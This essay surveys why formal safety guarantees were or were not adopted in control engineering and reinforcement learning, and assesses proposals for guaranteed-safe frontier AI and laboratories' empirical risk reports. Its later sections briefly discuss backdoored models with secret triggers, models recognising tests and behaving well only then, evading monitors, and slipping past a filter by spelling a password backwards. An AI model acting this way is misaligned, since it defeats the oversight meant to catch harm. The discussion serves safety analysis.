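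This flexibility suits a technology that is changing quickly, and it lets a company with an end-to-end network seek approval based on its test results. It also makes the work of approval authorities difficult, since two manufacturers may submit arguments that are hard to compare. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the international motoring federation, calls the rules a beginning and not a definitive validation of the technology.

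National law will determine much of the detail. The European Union already requires documents showing that a fully automated car poses no unreasonable risk, as well as performance tests. China has told the UN forum that it is preparing a more detailed national regulation based on the global draft. The UN vote does not by itself change US law. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, explains that each country is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of the rules, and must notify the forum in writing if it decides it cannot.

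## Why guarantees were adopted in some places and not in others

The new rules for driverless cars don't require manufacturers to provide a formal proof of safety, and most companies that use reinforcement learning have done so without one. Rawat gives the broadest account of their work, covering recommendation, bidding, ride dispatch, pricing, stock control, video compression, chip design and building cooling.

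### Where reinforcement learning runs

In the few cases that meet Rawat's standard of documentation, the learner usually has one narrow job inside an older system. The Chinese ride-hailing company DiDi is typical. Every two seconds, an ordinary matching algorithm pairs drivers with passengers so that the total score of the pairs is as high as possible. The learner supplies one term in each pair's score:

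γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) is the income that a driver at location s can expect over the rest of the day, s′ is the passenger's destination, and γ is the discount factor. If two trips pay the same fare, the one that ends where drivers soon find more work scores higher. If V is wrong, the matches get worse, but the matching algorithm still won't send one driver to two passengers. In a two-week test in five cities, the system raised drivers' income by about 1.3 per cent.

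Alibaba's restocking policy is narrow in a different way. A neural network sets a target stock level, and a fixed formula works out the order:

order = max(target − stock on hand and on its way, 0)

The formula comes from classical inventory theory, and planners can read the target. It also made training easier. Using such a formula reduced the number of tuning attempts one learning algorithm needed to beat a benchmark from 32 to seven. By October 2025 the policy was managing more than a million product-warehouse combinations.

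The only company on Rawat's list from outside the technology industry is a Chinese budget hotel chain. Its learning system set only one number, the average discount, because managers would not act on a room allocation they couldn't explain.

Rawat concludes from these cases that reinforcement learning works well where decisions repeat in large numbers and leave detailed records, a good existing system surrounds the learner, and mistakes are limited and reversible. Finance appears in the cases only in tests on historical data, and healthcare does not appear. Rawat's explanation is that people in these fields cannot experiment cheaply or safely on live decisions. However, Gazi and colleagues cite several recent clinical trials in which reinforcement learning personalised support for patients.

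The survey leaves out robotics and depends on what companies choose to publish. Samad, Bauer and colleagues (2020) report in *Industry Engagement with Control Research* that several members of an industry committee know of successful products that contain unpublicised control methods. Companies also have little reason to describe projects that failed. Rawat's profile is therefore good evidence of what successful, published projects have in common, but weaker evidence of why they succeeded.

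### What control engineers value

A committee of the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC) surveyed its 77 members in March 2018 about the practical impact of various control methods. Most of the members had spent their careers in industry, and 66 of the 77 responded. The table shows some of the results that IFAC (2019) published.

| Method | High impact | Low or no impact | High impact expected within five years |
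|---|---|---|---|
| PID control | 91% | 0% | 78% |
| Model-predictive control | 62% | 11% | 85% |
| Robust control | 26% | 35% | 42% |
| Nonlinear control | 21% | 44% | 42% |
| Adaptive control | 18% | 38% | 44% |

A PID controller reacts to the present error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. Robust control uses one fixed controller designed to stay stable on every machine that differs from a model by no more than a stated amount. Robust, nonlinear and adaptive control, which IFAC calls "crown jewels of control theory", got low ratings despite having some of the richest theory.

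These figures are opinions, not counts of working controllers. Only 9 per cent of members from the process industries, such as refining and chemicals, thought adaptive control had had a high impact, compared with 29 per cent of those from aerospace. But the aerospace figure represents only four of 14 respondents. Samad and colleagues conclude that control experts often don't know about successes outside their own industry. In its slides, IFAC (2018) reports no clear difference between members with industrial experience and those with academic experience, although the committee had checked only part of the data.

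### Model predictive control came before its proofs

Model predictive control (MPC), the repeated planning that Google tried for cooling, was the most highly rated advanced controller in the survey. It began in industry. *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* (Qin and Badgwell, 2003) traces its first application at Shell to 1973. Another group published the first description of working applications in 1976, calling the method "model predictive heuristic control".

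Linear quadratic Gaussian control (LQG), which grew out of work in the early 1960s, has a theorem guaranteeing that it stabilises any reasonable linear process if the model of the process is perfect. Aerospace engineers adopted it, but it had little impact in refineries and chemical plants. A plant often makes the most money when it runs at several of its limits, such as a maximum temperature, and LQG theory generally did not deal with limits. Qin and Badgwell think that culture may have mattered even more, since plant engineers had either never encountered LQG or thought it impractical.

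Model predictive control (MPC) put operating limits directly into the calculation. In one early application, it increased the flow of a valuable product from a refinery column, and the increase was worth $150,000 a year. Qin and Badgwell's supplier survey, begun in 1999, counted 4,542 MPC applications. Rawlings's *MPC* reproduces the survey's breakdown, which puts more than half of them in refining and petrochemicals and only 13 in aerospace and defence.

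An MPC controller can make a process unstable if it doesn't look far enough ahead. Suppose an error x doubles at every step unless the controller acts:

x_next = 2x + u

The controller minimises the squared error plus three times the squared control effort u. If it plans one step ahead from an error of x, it chooses u = −0.5x. The next error is 1.5x, so the error grows by half at every step. If it plans two steps ahead, it chooses u = −1.14x, and the error shrinks to 0.86x.

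Theorists solved this problem by changing how the plan ends:

1. The plan must finish in a region where some simple controller is known to keep the process stable and within its limits.
2. The calculation adds a final cost at least as large as the cost of using that simple controller from then on.
3. After one step, the rest of the old plan followed by the simple controller is still a possible plan. It costs less than the old plan did, by at least the cost of the step just taken.
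4. The best plan can only be cheaper still, so the planned cost falls at every step. It serves as a Lyapunov function, as in the proofs for adaptive control.

In the example, a final penalty of 10.3 times the squared error makes even the one-step planner stable, and each step then cuts the error to 0.45 times its previous value.

The stability theory for predictive control was well developed by about 2000, more than 25 years after Shell's first application. Engineers still often leave out the terminal conditions the theory uses because they are hard to design. *Design and Certification of Industrial Predictive Controllers*, a Cambridge thesis, tests whether a finished industrial controller is stable without them.

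Refineries could manage without a proof partly because mistakes were easy to contain. The earliest MPC software could only model processes that settle by themselves. MPC also typically sent new targets about once a minute to PID controllers that acted every second, so operators could switch it off and leave the PID controllers running.

Theory still contributed to model predictive control. Researchers had described the basic idea by 1963, and Qin and Badgwell credit industry with making it work on real plants, which then gave theorists new problems. The lack of a proof doesn't stop companies from adopting a useful controller. Self-tuning regulators ran in factories before anyone had proved them stable, and Rawat says reinforcement learning theory often trails practical success by years.

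### Assumptions that nobody can check

SafeOpt is the best example of a guarantee that failed because of its assumptions. Its proof requires a function norm that engineers cannot supply. This kind of problem explains why so many systems are graded "method used without its guarantee".

Some methods go unused even though their main requirement is usually easy to meet. For example, conservative bandits mainly need an estimate of how well a company's existing policy performs, but no company is publicly known to use these methods.

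### Requirements that nobody can write down

Building managers had never listed every unacceptable situation before they had to for BCOOLER, and some of the limits they wrote turned out to be wrong. Writing limits for a language model is harder because nobody has an exact measure of harmful text.

A clear limit makes a guarantee possible, but it doesn't fully explain adoption, because a company also needs a reason to want a guarantee. YouTube's video compression has an exact bitrate limit, yet the team chose a training method with no theorem about violations.

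### Cheaper substitutes

Recommender companies can test a new policy on a few users, and robot makers can test one in a simulator, where a fall does no damage. Both are much easier than satisfying the assumptions of a safety theorem.

Cost matters to industry generally. In another IFAC committee survey on what would drive improvements in the next generation of products, cost reduction was among the top three answers in seven of eight industries. The exception was medical technology, but only three people from that industry replied. Samad and colleagues observe that control researchers rarely treat cost reduction as a goal.

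A simple, easily tuned controller is often good enough. *On the Standard Performance Criteria for Applied Control Design* (2025) compared several controllers in simulation. Constrained MPC performed best, but a PID controller with protection against saturated actuators also did well and had only three main numbers to set. The reinforcement-learning controller took several days to tune. Many researchers now use learning to improve PID controllers instead of replacing them, according to *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025).

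Since 2007, Seagate has shipped billions of disk suspensions with controllers based on robust control, although PID control would have been simpler. The company wanted more performance from the hardware and could spread the design cost over a huge number of drives. The European Space Agency used robust control on its Rosetta spacecraft because traditional methods could not point the craft accurately enough with its large, flexible solar panels. Engineers have rarely adopted a demanding theory for its proofs alone. Although neither of these controllers learns, both cases suggest that engineers adopt such a theory when it delivers performance that simpler methods can't.

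### Certification

Airliners are the clearest case of certification favouring fixed controllers. They still fly with PID controllers whose gains follow a preset schedule for different flight conditions, the kind of schedule that adaptive control was meant to replace. Samad and colleagues attribute their continued use partly to the time certification takes.

Yet regulators have approved products that adapt in service. In 2016 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the MiniMed 670G, an insulin pump that adjusts its gains, delivery limits and model of the patient as it runs. More than 200,000 patients were using it by 2020. Its public description includes adaptive control but no stability theorem, so the pump is rated "idea borrowed". The Airbus A350 also estimates some properties of its actuators in flight, but uses the estimates to detect faults, not to steer. Airbus tested this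 software extensively before certification.

Companies also freeze learned policies where no regulator requires it. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, point out that most reinforcement-learning systems, including famous game-playing programs, stop learning once they are in use. One exception is the code-suggestion tool Cursor Tab, whose model was replaced every couple of hours with one trained on programmers' latest responses. Another is ride-hailing company Lyft's matching system, which learns from each day's rides. Its developers said that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult", and they tested it extensively by alternating it with the old system. DiDi's system also learns while in use, updating its location values every ten seconds.

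The cost of correcting a mistake is another reason to freeze a controller. An engineer can retune a single chemical reactor's controller on site, but a fault in a controller that runs in hundreds of thousands of cars may require a recall.

The main standards do not require a theorem about learning. ASTM's F3269 relies on a monitor and a backup around the learned component, the UN's 2026 rules for driverless cars rely on a safety case, and ISO 13849 relies on a dependable stop function. F3269 does cover learning in flight, since one of its worked examples is an adaptive flight controller. It is unclear whether any standard from 2025 or 2026 accepts a theorem about learning as sufficient evidence, or lets a certified component keep learning without further approval.

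### Academic incentives

Researchers get credit for new theorems even if nobody uses them. Mayne (2015), a leading MPC theorist, wrote that some MPC research pays too little attention to industrial needs and that some proposals are too complex to apply.

Industry and academia have also drifted apart. In the 1960s, most leaders of the IEEE Control Systems Society, a professional body for control researchers, worked in industry. By 2020, the society had gone almost a decade without a leader from industry. Companies remained interested in control, however. The number of patents mentioning control systems grew more than sevenfold between 1998 and 2017, over twice as fast as patents overall.

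In Google's work on data-centre cooling, the researchers did not use their own theorem because its formula was too conservative to be practical. A lack of incentive doesn't explain this, since they worked for the company that owned the plant.

### A missing rule for release

Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, offer a rival explanation. They argue that learned policies rarely reach production in safety-critical plants because operators have no principled way to decide whether to release one. Their method supplies a rule:

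1. The operator describes the conditions that the policy must handle, and sets the highest acceptable failure probability, by default 5 per cent.
2. Software tests the policy in a simulator, concentrating on conditions where it is close to failing. A neural network turns the results into a risk score p.
3. The software calculates a correction q from the network's mistakes on 500 other policies.
4. It releases the policy if p + q is at most 0.05 and rejects it if p is above 0.05. Otherwise it makes no decision, and a PID or MPC controller runs the plant.

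With q = 0.01, for example, the rule would release a policy that scores 0.03 and make no decision about one that scores 0.045.

The theorem bounds the probability that the rule releases an unsafe policy at 10 per cent. In simulations of a paper mill and a chemical plant, 4.4 per cent of released policies were unsafe, compared with 8.6 per cent for the best alternative method. The rule reached a decision on 88.6 per cent of policies.

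The guarantee is weaker than it may sound, because the 10 per cent is a share of all the policies tested, not of those released. If the rule released 20 policies out of 100, ten of those 20 could be unsafe without breaking the guarantee. The proof also assumes that the new policy comes from the same source as the 500 others. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that selecting policies can violate this assumption, and an operator would naturally select by submitting only the most promising candidate. The simulator also has to resemble the real plant.

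Jang and colleagues are probably right that a clear rule for release helps. YouTube, Meta and Kuaishou used live tests as their rule, and they released their policies. But a plant where live tests are too risky has to rely on a simulator, and a release rule based on a simulator again depends on assumptions that nobody can check.

### Cases and conditions

The table compares some of the main cases on five conditions that might make adoption easier. "Regulator" means that a civilian authority sets safety requirements for the product. The entries are judgements based on public evidence, and a dozen selected cases cannot separate the effect of one condition from another.

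Nearly every system has a trusted fallback, which suggests that companies want one before they release any learner. Regulators are involved in cases at all three grades, so their involvement does not seem to decide how much theory a company uses. The clearest difference between cases is how hard mistakes are to undo. Engineers mostly used a method from the theory when mistakes were hard to undo and they could predict the machine's behaviour a few seconds ahead. When mistakes were easier to undo, companies tended to borrow an idea from the theory and measure how well it worked. The Swiss accelerators are an exception, perhaps because one of SafeOpt's inventors was on the team. Waymo is another, since its mistakes can be fatal but its published safety material does not rely on any theorem about driving. No case in the table has reached the grade "guarantee in force".

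| Case | Predictable over a short time | Measurable limits | Trusted fallback | Reversible errors | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Method used without its guarantee** | | | | | |
| Auto GCAS on the F-16 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Military |
| X-62A safety trips | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Military |
| JDAM autopilot | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Military |
| Mobileye's distance rule | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
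| 3Laws Supervisor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Swiss accelerators | No | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Unclear |
| **Idea borrowed** | | | | | |
| MiniMed 670G insulin pump | Partly | Yes | Unclear | No | Yes |
| BCOOLER | Partly | Mostly | Yes | Mostly | No |
| YouTube video compression | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| YouTube and Kuaishou recommendations | No | Engagement only | Yes | Mostly | No |
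| **No visible influence** | | | | | |
| Meta's bidding rule | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Waymo's taxis | Partly | Partly | Unclear | No | Yes |

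## Proposals for formal guarantees on frontier AI

Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, can make mistakes that are as hard to undo as a crash. Engineers can predict a machine's motion over the next few seconds, but nobody can predict the effects of a piece of advice, or of a software agent's day of unsupervised work, in the same way. Some researchers nevertheless want these models to have formal guarantees, and a British government programme has been building tools for this since 2024.

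### World model, specification and verifier

The best-known statement of the idea is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). In their sense, a guaranteed safe system comes with three things:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect everything outside it, including what is uncertain about those effects.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. It should express a level of risk that society has chosen, ideally by collective deliberation.
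- A verifier produces evidence that the system satisfies the specification if the world model is right. Other people can audit this evidence.

The evidence can be a proof that covers every input, or an upper bound on the probability of violating the specification. Where neither is available, Dalrymple and colleagues accept an estimate of such a bound that converges to the correct value with more computation. These correspond roughly to the absolute, probabilistic and eventual promises in the first section.

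Proponents of formal guarantees argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in a very capable model. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways round its safety measures within a day of its release. Someone could plant a backdoor that responds only to a secret trigger and is practically impossible to find by testing. A model might also detect when it is being tested and behave well only then.

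These are strong objections to relying on tests, but the paper's comparison with bridges is a weaker argument for proofs. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but now that engineers understand structures better, fewer than 0.4 per cent fail per decade. Bridge builders also test their materials and add wide safety margins, so this history supports numerical safety standards more than it supports proofs.

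### A controller for a power grid

In *Safeguarded AI*, the British programme's plan of May 2026, Ammann mentions a neural network that keeps a power grid stable. A simplified version of this example shows how the three parts fit together.

When a power station fails, demand exceeds supply, the remaining generators slow down, and the grid's frequency falls. A basic world model gives the initial rate of fall:

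rate of fall = p · f₀ / 2H

Here p is the share of power lost, f₀ is the normal frequency, and H measures, in seconds, how much energy the spinning generators store. With f₀ = 50 hertz, H = 5 and a loss of 5 per cent, the frequency falls by 0.25 hertz per second.

The specification might require the frequency to stay above 49 hertz after any loss of up to 5 per cent. Suppose the controller steadily increases battery output until it replaces all the lost power after six seconds. The average rate of fall is then half the initial rate, so the frequency drops by 0.75 hertz, to 49.25. This calculation proves that the controller meets the specification, and it also covers every smaller loss and every larger value of H.

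Wind and solar farms usually add less stored energy than the generators they replace. If the inertia constant H drops to 2.5, the same controller lets the frequency fall to 48.5 hertz. The proof is still valid, but one of its assumptions no longer holds. Engineers can deal with this because H has a physical meaning and they can estimate it while the grid runs. SafeOpt's function norm had no physical meaning, and engineers could not estimate it during operation.

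A real grid has thousands of interacting parts, and a neural controller won't follow such a neat pattern. Ammann doubts that anyone could find an ordinary proof for it and suggests a neural certificate instead. A second neural network learns to act as a Lyapunov function, the kind of measure that adaptive control uses to prove stability. A separate program then checks that the function's value falls from every state in the permitted range. Finding the certificate may take a lot of computing, but checking it takes much less.

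The plan also includes a run-time monitor and a backup controller, as on an aircraft. It allows specifications that compare the risk of harm with the risk of doing nothing, which makes sense for a power grid that could black out no matter what the controller does.

### A general assistant

Each part becomes much harder to supply for an assistant that answers questions, writes software and sends email.

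The world model would have to include people, because the effects of an answer depend on who asked for it and why. A program that scans a network for weak points, for example, can help an administrator or a thief. Dalrymple and colleagues say that where a model cannot be exact, it should overestimate the range of possible outcomes. This works for the grid, where engineers can assume a low value of H. For an assistant, it would mean assuming that any reader might put any information to its worst use, and the verifier would then reject most useful answers.

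The specification is no easier to write, because harm and causation are difficult to define formally. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using several specifications at once or learning them from data. A learned specification can be wrong in the same way as the cost model in Safe RLHF. A hand-written rule can be exact but easy to evade. For example, a filter could provably stop an assistant from printing any password on a list, but the assistant could still reveal one by spelling it backwards.

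The verifier also has far more possible outputs to cover. BCOOLER, the cooling controller, could check its candidate commands one by one, but an assistant writing a reply of 100 tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10⁵⁰⁰ possible replies. A proof would have to cover them all without listing them, probably by reasoning about the network's internal workings, which researchers only partly understand.

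### Bengio's bound on the probability of harm

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and one of Dalrymple's co-authors, proposed a version in which an AI system weighs many theories of the world against the available data, rather than relying on a single correct world model. The system estimates how likely an action is to cause harm under each theory, and a safety filter blocks the action if a cautious estimate exceeds a set limit.

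Suppose the data give three theories the following support:

| Theory | Support from the data | Probability that the action causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 9% | 2% |
| C | 1% | 50% |

The weighted average risk is 0.77 per cent, so a filter that used the average would allow the action under a limit of 1 per cent. A more cautious filter might use the worst theory with at least 5 per cent support, which is B. The risk under B is 2 per cent, so this filter would block the action.

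If C is true, both estimates are far too low. The bound therefore depends on the true theory being among the candidates and having enough support. More data normally increases support for a true theory, but little data exists on catastrophes that have never happened. Someone also has to define harm.

Computing the bound is also difficult, because a neural network can only approximately weigh so many theories. The approximation may improve with more computing, as Dalrymple and colleagues' definition requires, but an operator can't infer from this how wrong the current estimate is.

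### The Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to a programme called Safeguarded AI, led first by David Dalrymple and now by Nora Ammann. The original plan, from early 2024, centred on a "gatekeeper". Developers would use a powerful model to produce systems for particular jobs and release only those that passed formal verification, rather than give the public direct access to the model. *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, 2025) reports that nine teams were to work on guarantees for safety-critical uses. ARIA suggested applications including energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications.

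The programme then changed direction twice. In November 2025, ARIA cancelled an £18 million strand to develop machine-learning methods for the gatekeeper. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that commercial models would probably soon have the necessary abilities anyway, and that ARIA would more likely than not have rejected every applicant.

ARIA later dropped the second phase of its work on physical systems and moved the money towards cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. The gatekeeper was meant to be a safer alternative to general chat services, which companies were already selling. Ammann adds that an international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely to be reached in time.

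By December 2026, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. A further call offers each team £2.5 million to £3.5 million, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. Teams work in eight-week cycles, and ARIA has a separate group attack each verified system.

The programme has so far produced mostly foundational work. ARIA lists 22 projects on theory, several of them marked as closed in its *Funded projects*. One applied team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes and is now working with industrial partners. There appears to be no public record of the programme running a controller with a quantitative guarantee on a working grid or supply chain. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

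ARIA cites speed and politics as its reasons for the changes, which don't show that its researchers tried and failed to guarantee a physical system. But a grid controller is one of the more favourable cases for the original idea, and ARIA's retreat from physical systems makes an early test less likely.

### The critics' argument

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, finds it puzzling that leading advocates have mostly dismissed limits that engineers have understood for decades. The argument runs roughly as follows:

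1. A guarantee that an AI system will cause no harm in the physical world requires a model of that world.
2. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules from which a computer could derive every relevant effect.
3. Even with complete rules, nobody could gather accurate enough data about the starting conditions.
4. A proof about an inaccurate model gives no strong guarantee about the real world.
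5. Strong guarantees for AI systems that act in the real world are therefore out of reach.

Both sides agree that a world model is needed, since Dalrymple and colleagues make it part of their definition. Biology is the best example of a field where the rules for such a model are missing. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that some proposals ask for something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Scientists don't yet know what all human DNA does, and predicting the effects of a new molecule could also require quantum chemistry.

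The fourth step is the weakest. A model can be wrong in detail and still support a valid guarantee, provided it overestimates the danger. Mobileye's distance rule, for example, needs a figure for the hardest a driver might brake, but no theory of tyre chemistry. Proponents can therefore answer Dickson wherever a pessimistic model still allows useful actions. That includes some vehicles and probably some grids, but not a general assistant.

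Critics often cite the halting problem, a theorem that no program can decide for every other program whether it will ever stop. Steve Omohundro, who wrote a 2023 paper on provably safe systems with the physicist Max Tegmark, replied in the discussion of Dickson's essay that engineers do not need to verify every possible program, because they can design their systems to be verifiable. This is a good answer for software and for machines built from scratch, but it doesn't help with people or living cells, which nobody designed to be verifiable. Another commenter, who strongly supports software that carries its own proofs, still called the proposals "wildly unrealistic".

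Proponents can also say that the guarantees are meant for bounded applications. Ammann's plan covers planning tools, industrial controllers and verified software, and includes no guarantee that a chatbot will never cause harm. If so, critics and proponents disagree less than they seem to.

The remaining disagreement is about whether bounded systems can compete with general ones. Dalrymple and colleagues think guaranteed systems could remain competitive. The FAR.AI speaker welcomes verified tools but thinks building them instead of general AI would be uncompetitive. ARIA's explanation for dropping the gatekeeper supports the speaker's view, at least for now.

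Some critics go further and offer impossibility proofs. In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove that a system cannot be safe, trusted and generally intelligent at once. But they define a safe system as one that never makes a false claim, and a generally intelligent one as one that always matches or exceeds human ability. A useful system could meet neither definition without harming anyone.

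Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that even simplified forms of checking a system's own meaning are NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. Omohundro's reply applies again, because a designer can try to avoid the hard cases.

### What cheaper proofs change

Omohundro expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and thought this would make safety applications possible. AI has made rapid progress in theorem proving. In 2024, DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (Ammann, 2026, *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*). AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

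Software verification has changed just as quickly. According to Ammann, verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about 27 person-years. On a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, ordinary AI models produced verified code for 82 per cent of the tasks in one proof language, 44 per cent in another and 27 per cent in a third.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), far more than anyone could review. A much smaller program checks them, so people need to trust only that program and the statements it checked.

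A mathematical problem usually comes with an exact statement of what has to be proved, but safety engineers seldom start with one, and a poor statement can make a proof worthless. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. ARIA expects proof checkers to give AI systems feedback that is harder to cheat than ordinary tests. That is probably right, but a system can still exploit a gap in the specification.

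The obstacles in earlier sections differ in how much they have to do with proof effort.

| Obstacle | Earlier example | What cheap proofs change |
|---|---|---|
| Too many cases to check | Half a trillion cases in the ACAS X table | A lot, if AI can find arguments that cover many cases at once |
| Bounds too loose to use | Google's theory of safe exploration for cooling | Something, where better mathematics could tighten the bound |
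| Unknown facts about the machine | SafeOpt's norm, or the brakes of the car in front | Almost nothing |
| A wrong or incomplete specification | BCOOLER's temperature limits | A little, since AI can search for gaps, but people must decide what they want |
| Inaccurate sensors | Distance readings for a robot's safety filter | Nothing |

The record from control engineering is probably too optimistic a guide for a general assistant, even though none of the main deployed cases reached the level "guarantee in force". An assistant can take many more actions than those machines, there is no agreed measure of the harm it might do, and there is often no safe fallback once someone has acted on its advice. Proofs that are easy to produce do little to solve these problems.

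The record from control systems may be too pessimistic a guide for software. A processor's response to each instruction follows a written specification, whereas a robot can meet conditions its designers didn't assume, such as a wetter floor. The world model for software is therefore nearly complete before verification starts, and the effort of writing proofs was a large part of the problem. Agents that work entirely inside a computer share this advantage as long as the property being verified also concerns the computer, such as which files an agent can open.

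AI can also help draft world models and specifications. People would then have to audit the drafts, and Ammann expects trust to concentrate in those documents as proofs get longer. One open question listed in the plan is how much this approach depends on the helping models themselves being aligned and reliable.

### What laboratories offer instead

Frontier laboratories release their models without formal proofs about how the models behave. Their public arguments for safety are empirical. Like Waymo's safety case, they divide the danger into parts and give evidence about each. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is a detailed example. It is 186 pages long and covers three kinds of catastrophic risk, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an outside guide to the report. One is misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

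The case on misalignment has eight main claims, and three ideas cover much of it. The first is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities". The second is that severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely. The third is that if a model did try to cause harm, safeguards such as monitoring, restricted computing environments and code review would probably limit the damage. The evidence includes experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, and tests of the current models.

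The strength of such an argument depends on how independent its parts are. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is secretly misaligned and a 10 per cent chance that monitoring would miss the resulting harm. If the two are independent, the combined risk is 1 per cent. But a model that could hide its aims from testers might also be good at evading monitors, and the combined risk could then approach 10 per cent. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

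METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this case in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low, though only as a best guess. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

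A safety argument that relies on a model's limited capability has a serious weakness, because it stops holding as models improve. By contrast, a safety filter's proof holds however capable the learner becomes, as long as the filter's assumptions remain true.

For their review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. METR had much more access for a second review, in November, which covered the risks from AI that automates research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

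Reports of this kind are new. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described the risk from the company's summer 2025 models as "very low, but not fully negligible". In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of AI agents inside the companies, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

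Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Good scores on alignment tests are hard to interpret because training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests. Waymo could check its safety argument against crash counts once its taxis were on the road, but an AI company cannot responsibly wait for catastrophes to find out whether its argument was wrong.

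Statistical certificates provide stronger evidence than tests but weaker evidence than proofs. The abstract of a June 2026 keynote, *Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems* (PLDI, 2026), describes certificates for properties such as secure code generation and the risk of catastrophic conversations, with stronger guarantees than benchmarks give.

In the simplest version, testers define a large set of conversations and sample from it at random. If 3,000 sampled conversations contain no failure, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 1,000 conversations in the set would fail. This probabilistic guarantee covers only that set. An attacker doesn't choose conversations at random, and one failure in 1,000 would be far too many if the failure were catastrophic.

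Guaranteed safe AI gets a rating of "no visible influence" on frontier models because there is no public record of a laboratory basing a release on a world model, a formal specification and a verifier.

### Proof around the model

Proofs are more useful for the software and hardware around a model. The seL4 kernel controls which programs can use which parts of a computer's memory. In August 2026, Proofcraft (2026) completed a proof that, on a common family of ARM processors, seL4 prevents a program from learning information without authorisation. The earlier DARPA programme HACMS put verified software, including seL4, on real vehicles. Expert attackers could not break the flight-control software, even on a crewed helicopter.

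An AI agent could run in one compartment of a system built on the seL4 kernel while passwords and safety controls sit in another. The kernel's proof applies regardless of how the agent thinks, as long as a published list of assumptions holds, and an outsider can test those assumptions against a particular installation. This makes a "guarantee in force" feasible for a narrow property such as isolation. There appears to be no public record of a frontier laboratory running its agents on seL4.

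Researchers are extending proofs to more of the computer. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof of everything a Linux process does while it runs one complete program. The proof covers the final machine code, so it doesn't rely on the compiler being free of bugs. *Full-stack verification is the new trend* (Fonseca) describes a company that is formalising the language of Nvidia's graphics chips to prove that the programs on them are correct. Such a proof could show that a chip carries out a model's arithmetic as intended, but correct arithmetic may still produce a harmful answer.

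Operators of critical infrastructure are interested in the same approach. At an August 2026 workshop, Idaho National Laboratory asked experts how formal methods could set guaranteed boundaries on AI systems whose own behaviour is unpredictable (*Grounded Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence for National Security (GRAINS) Workshop Breakout Questions*, 2026). Such a boundary works best when the agent needs few ways through it. A pump controller may need only one command with a fixed range, which a simple verified program can check. But an office assistant has to send email, and a proof about the kernel does not cover what an email persuades its reader to do.
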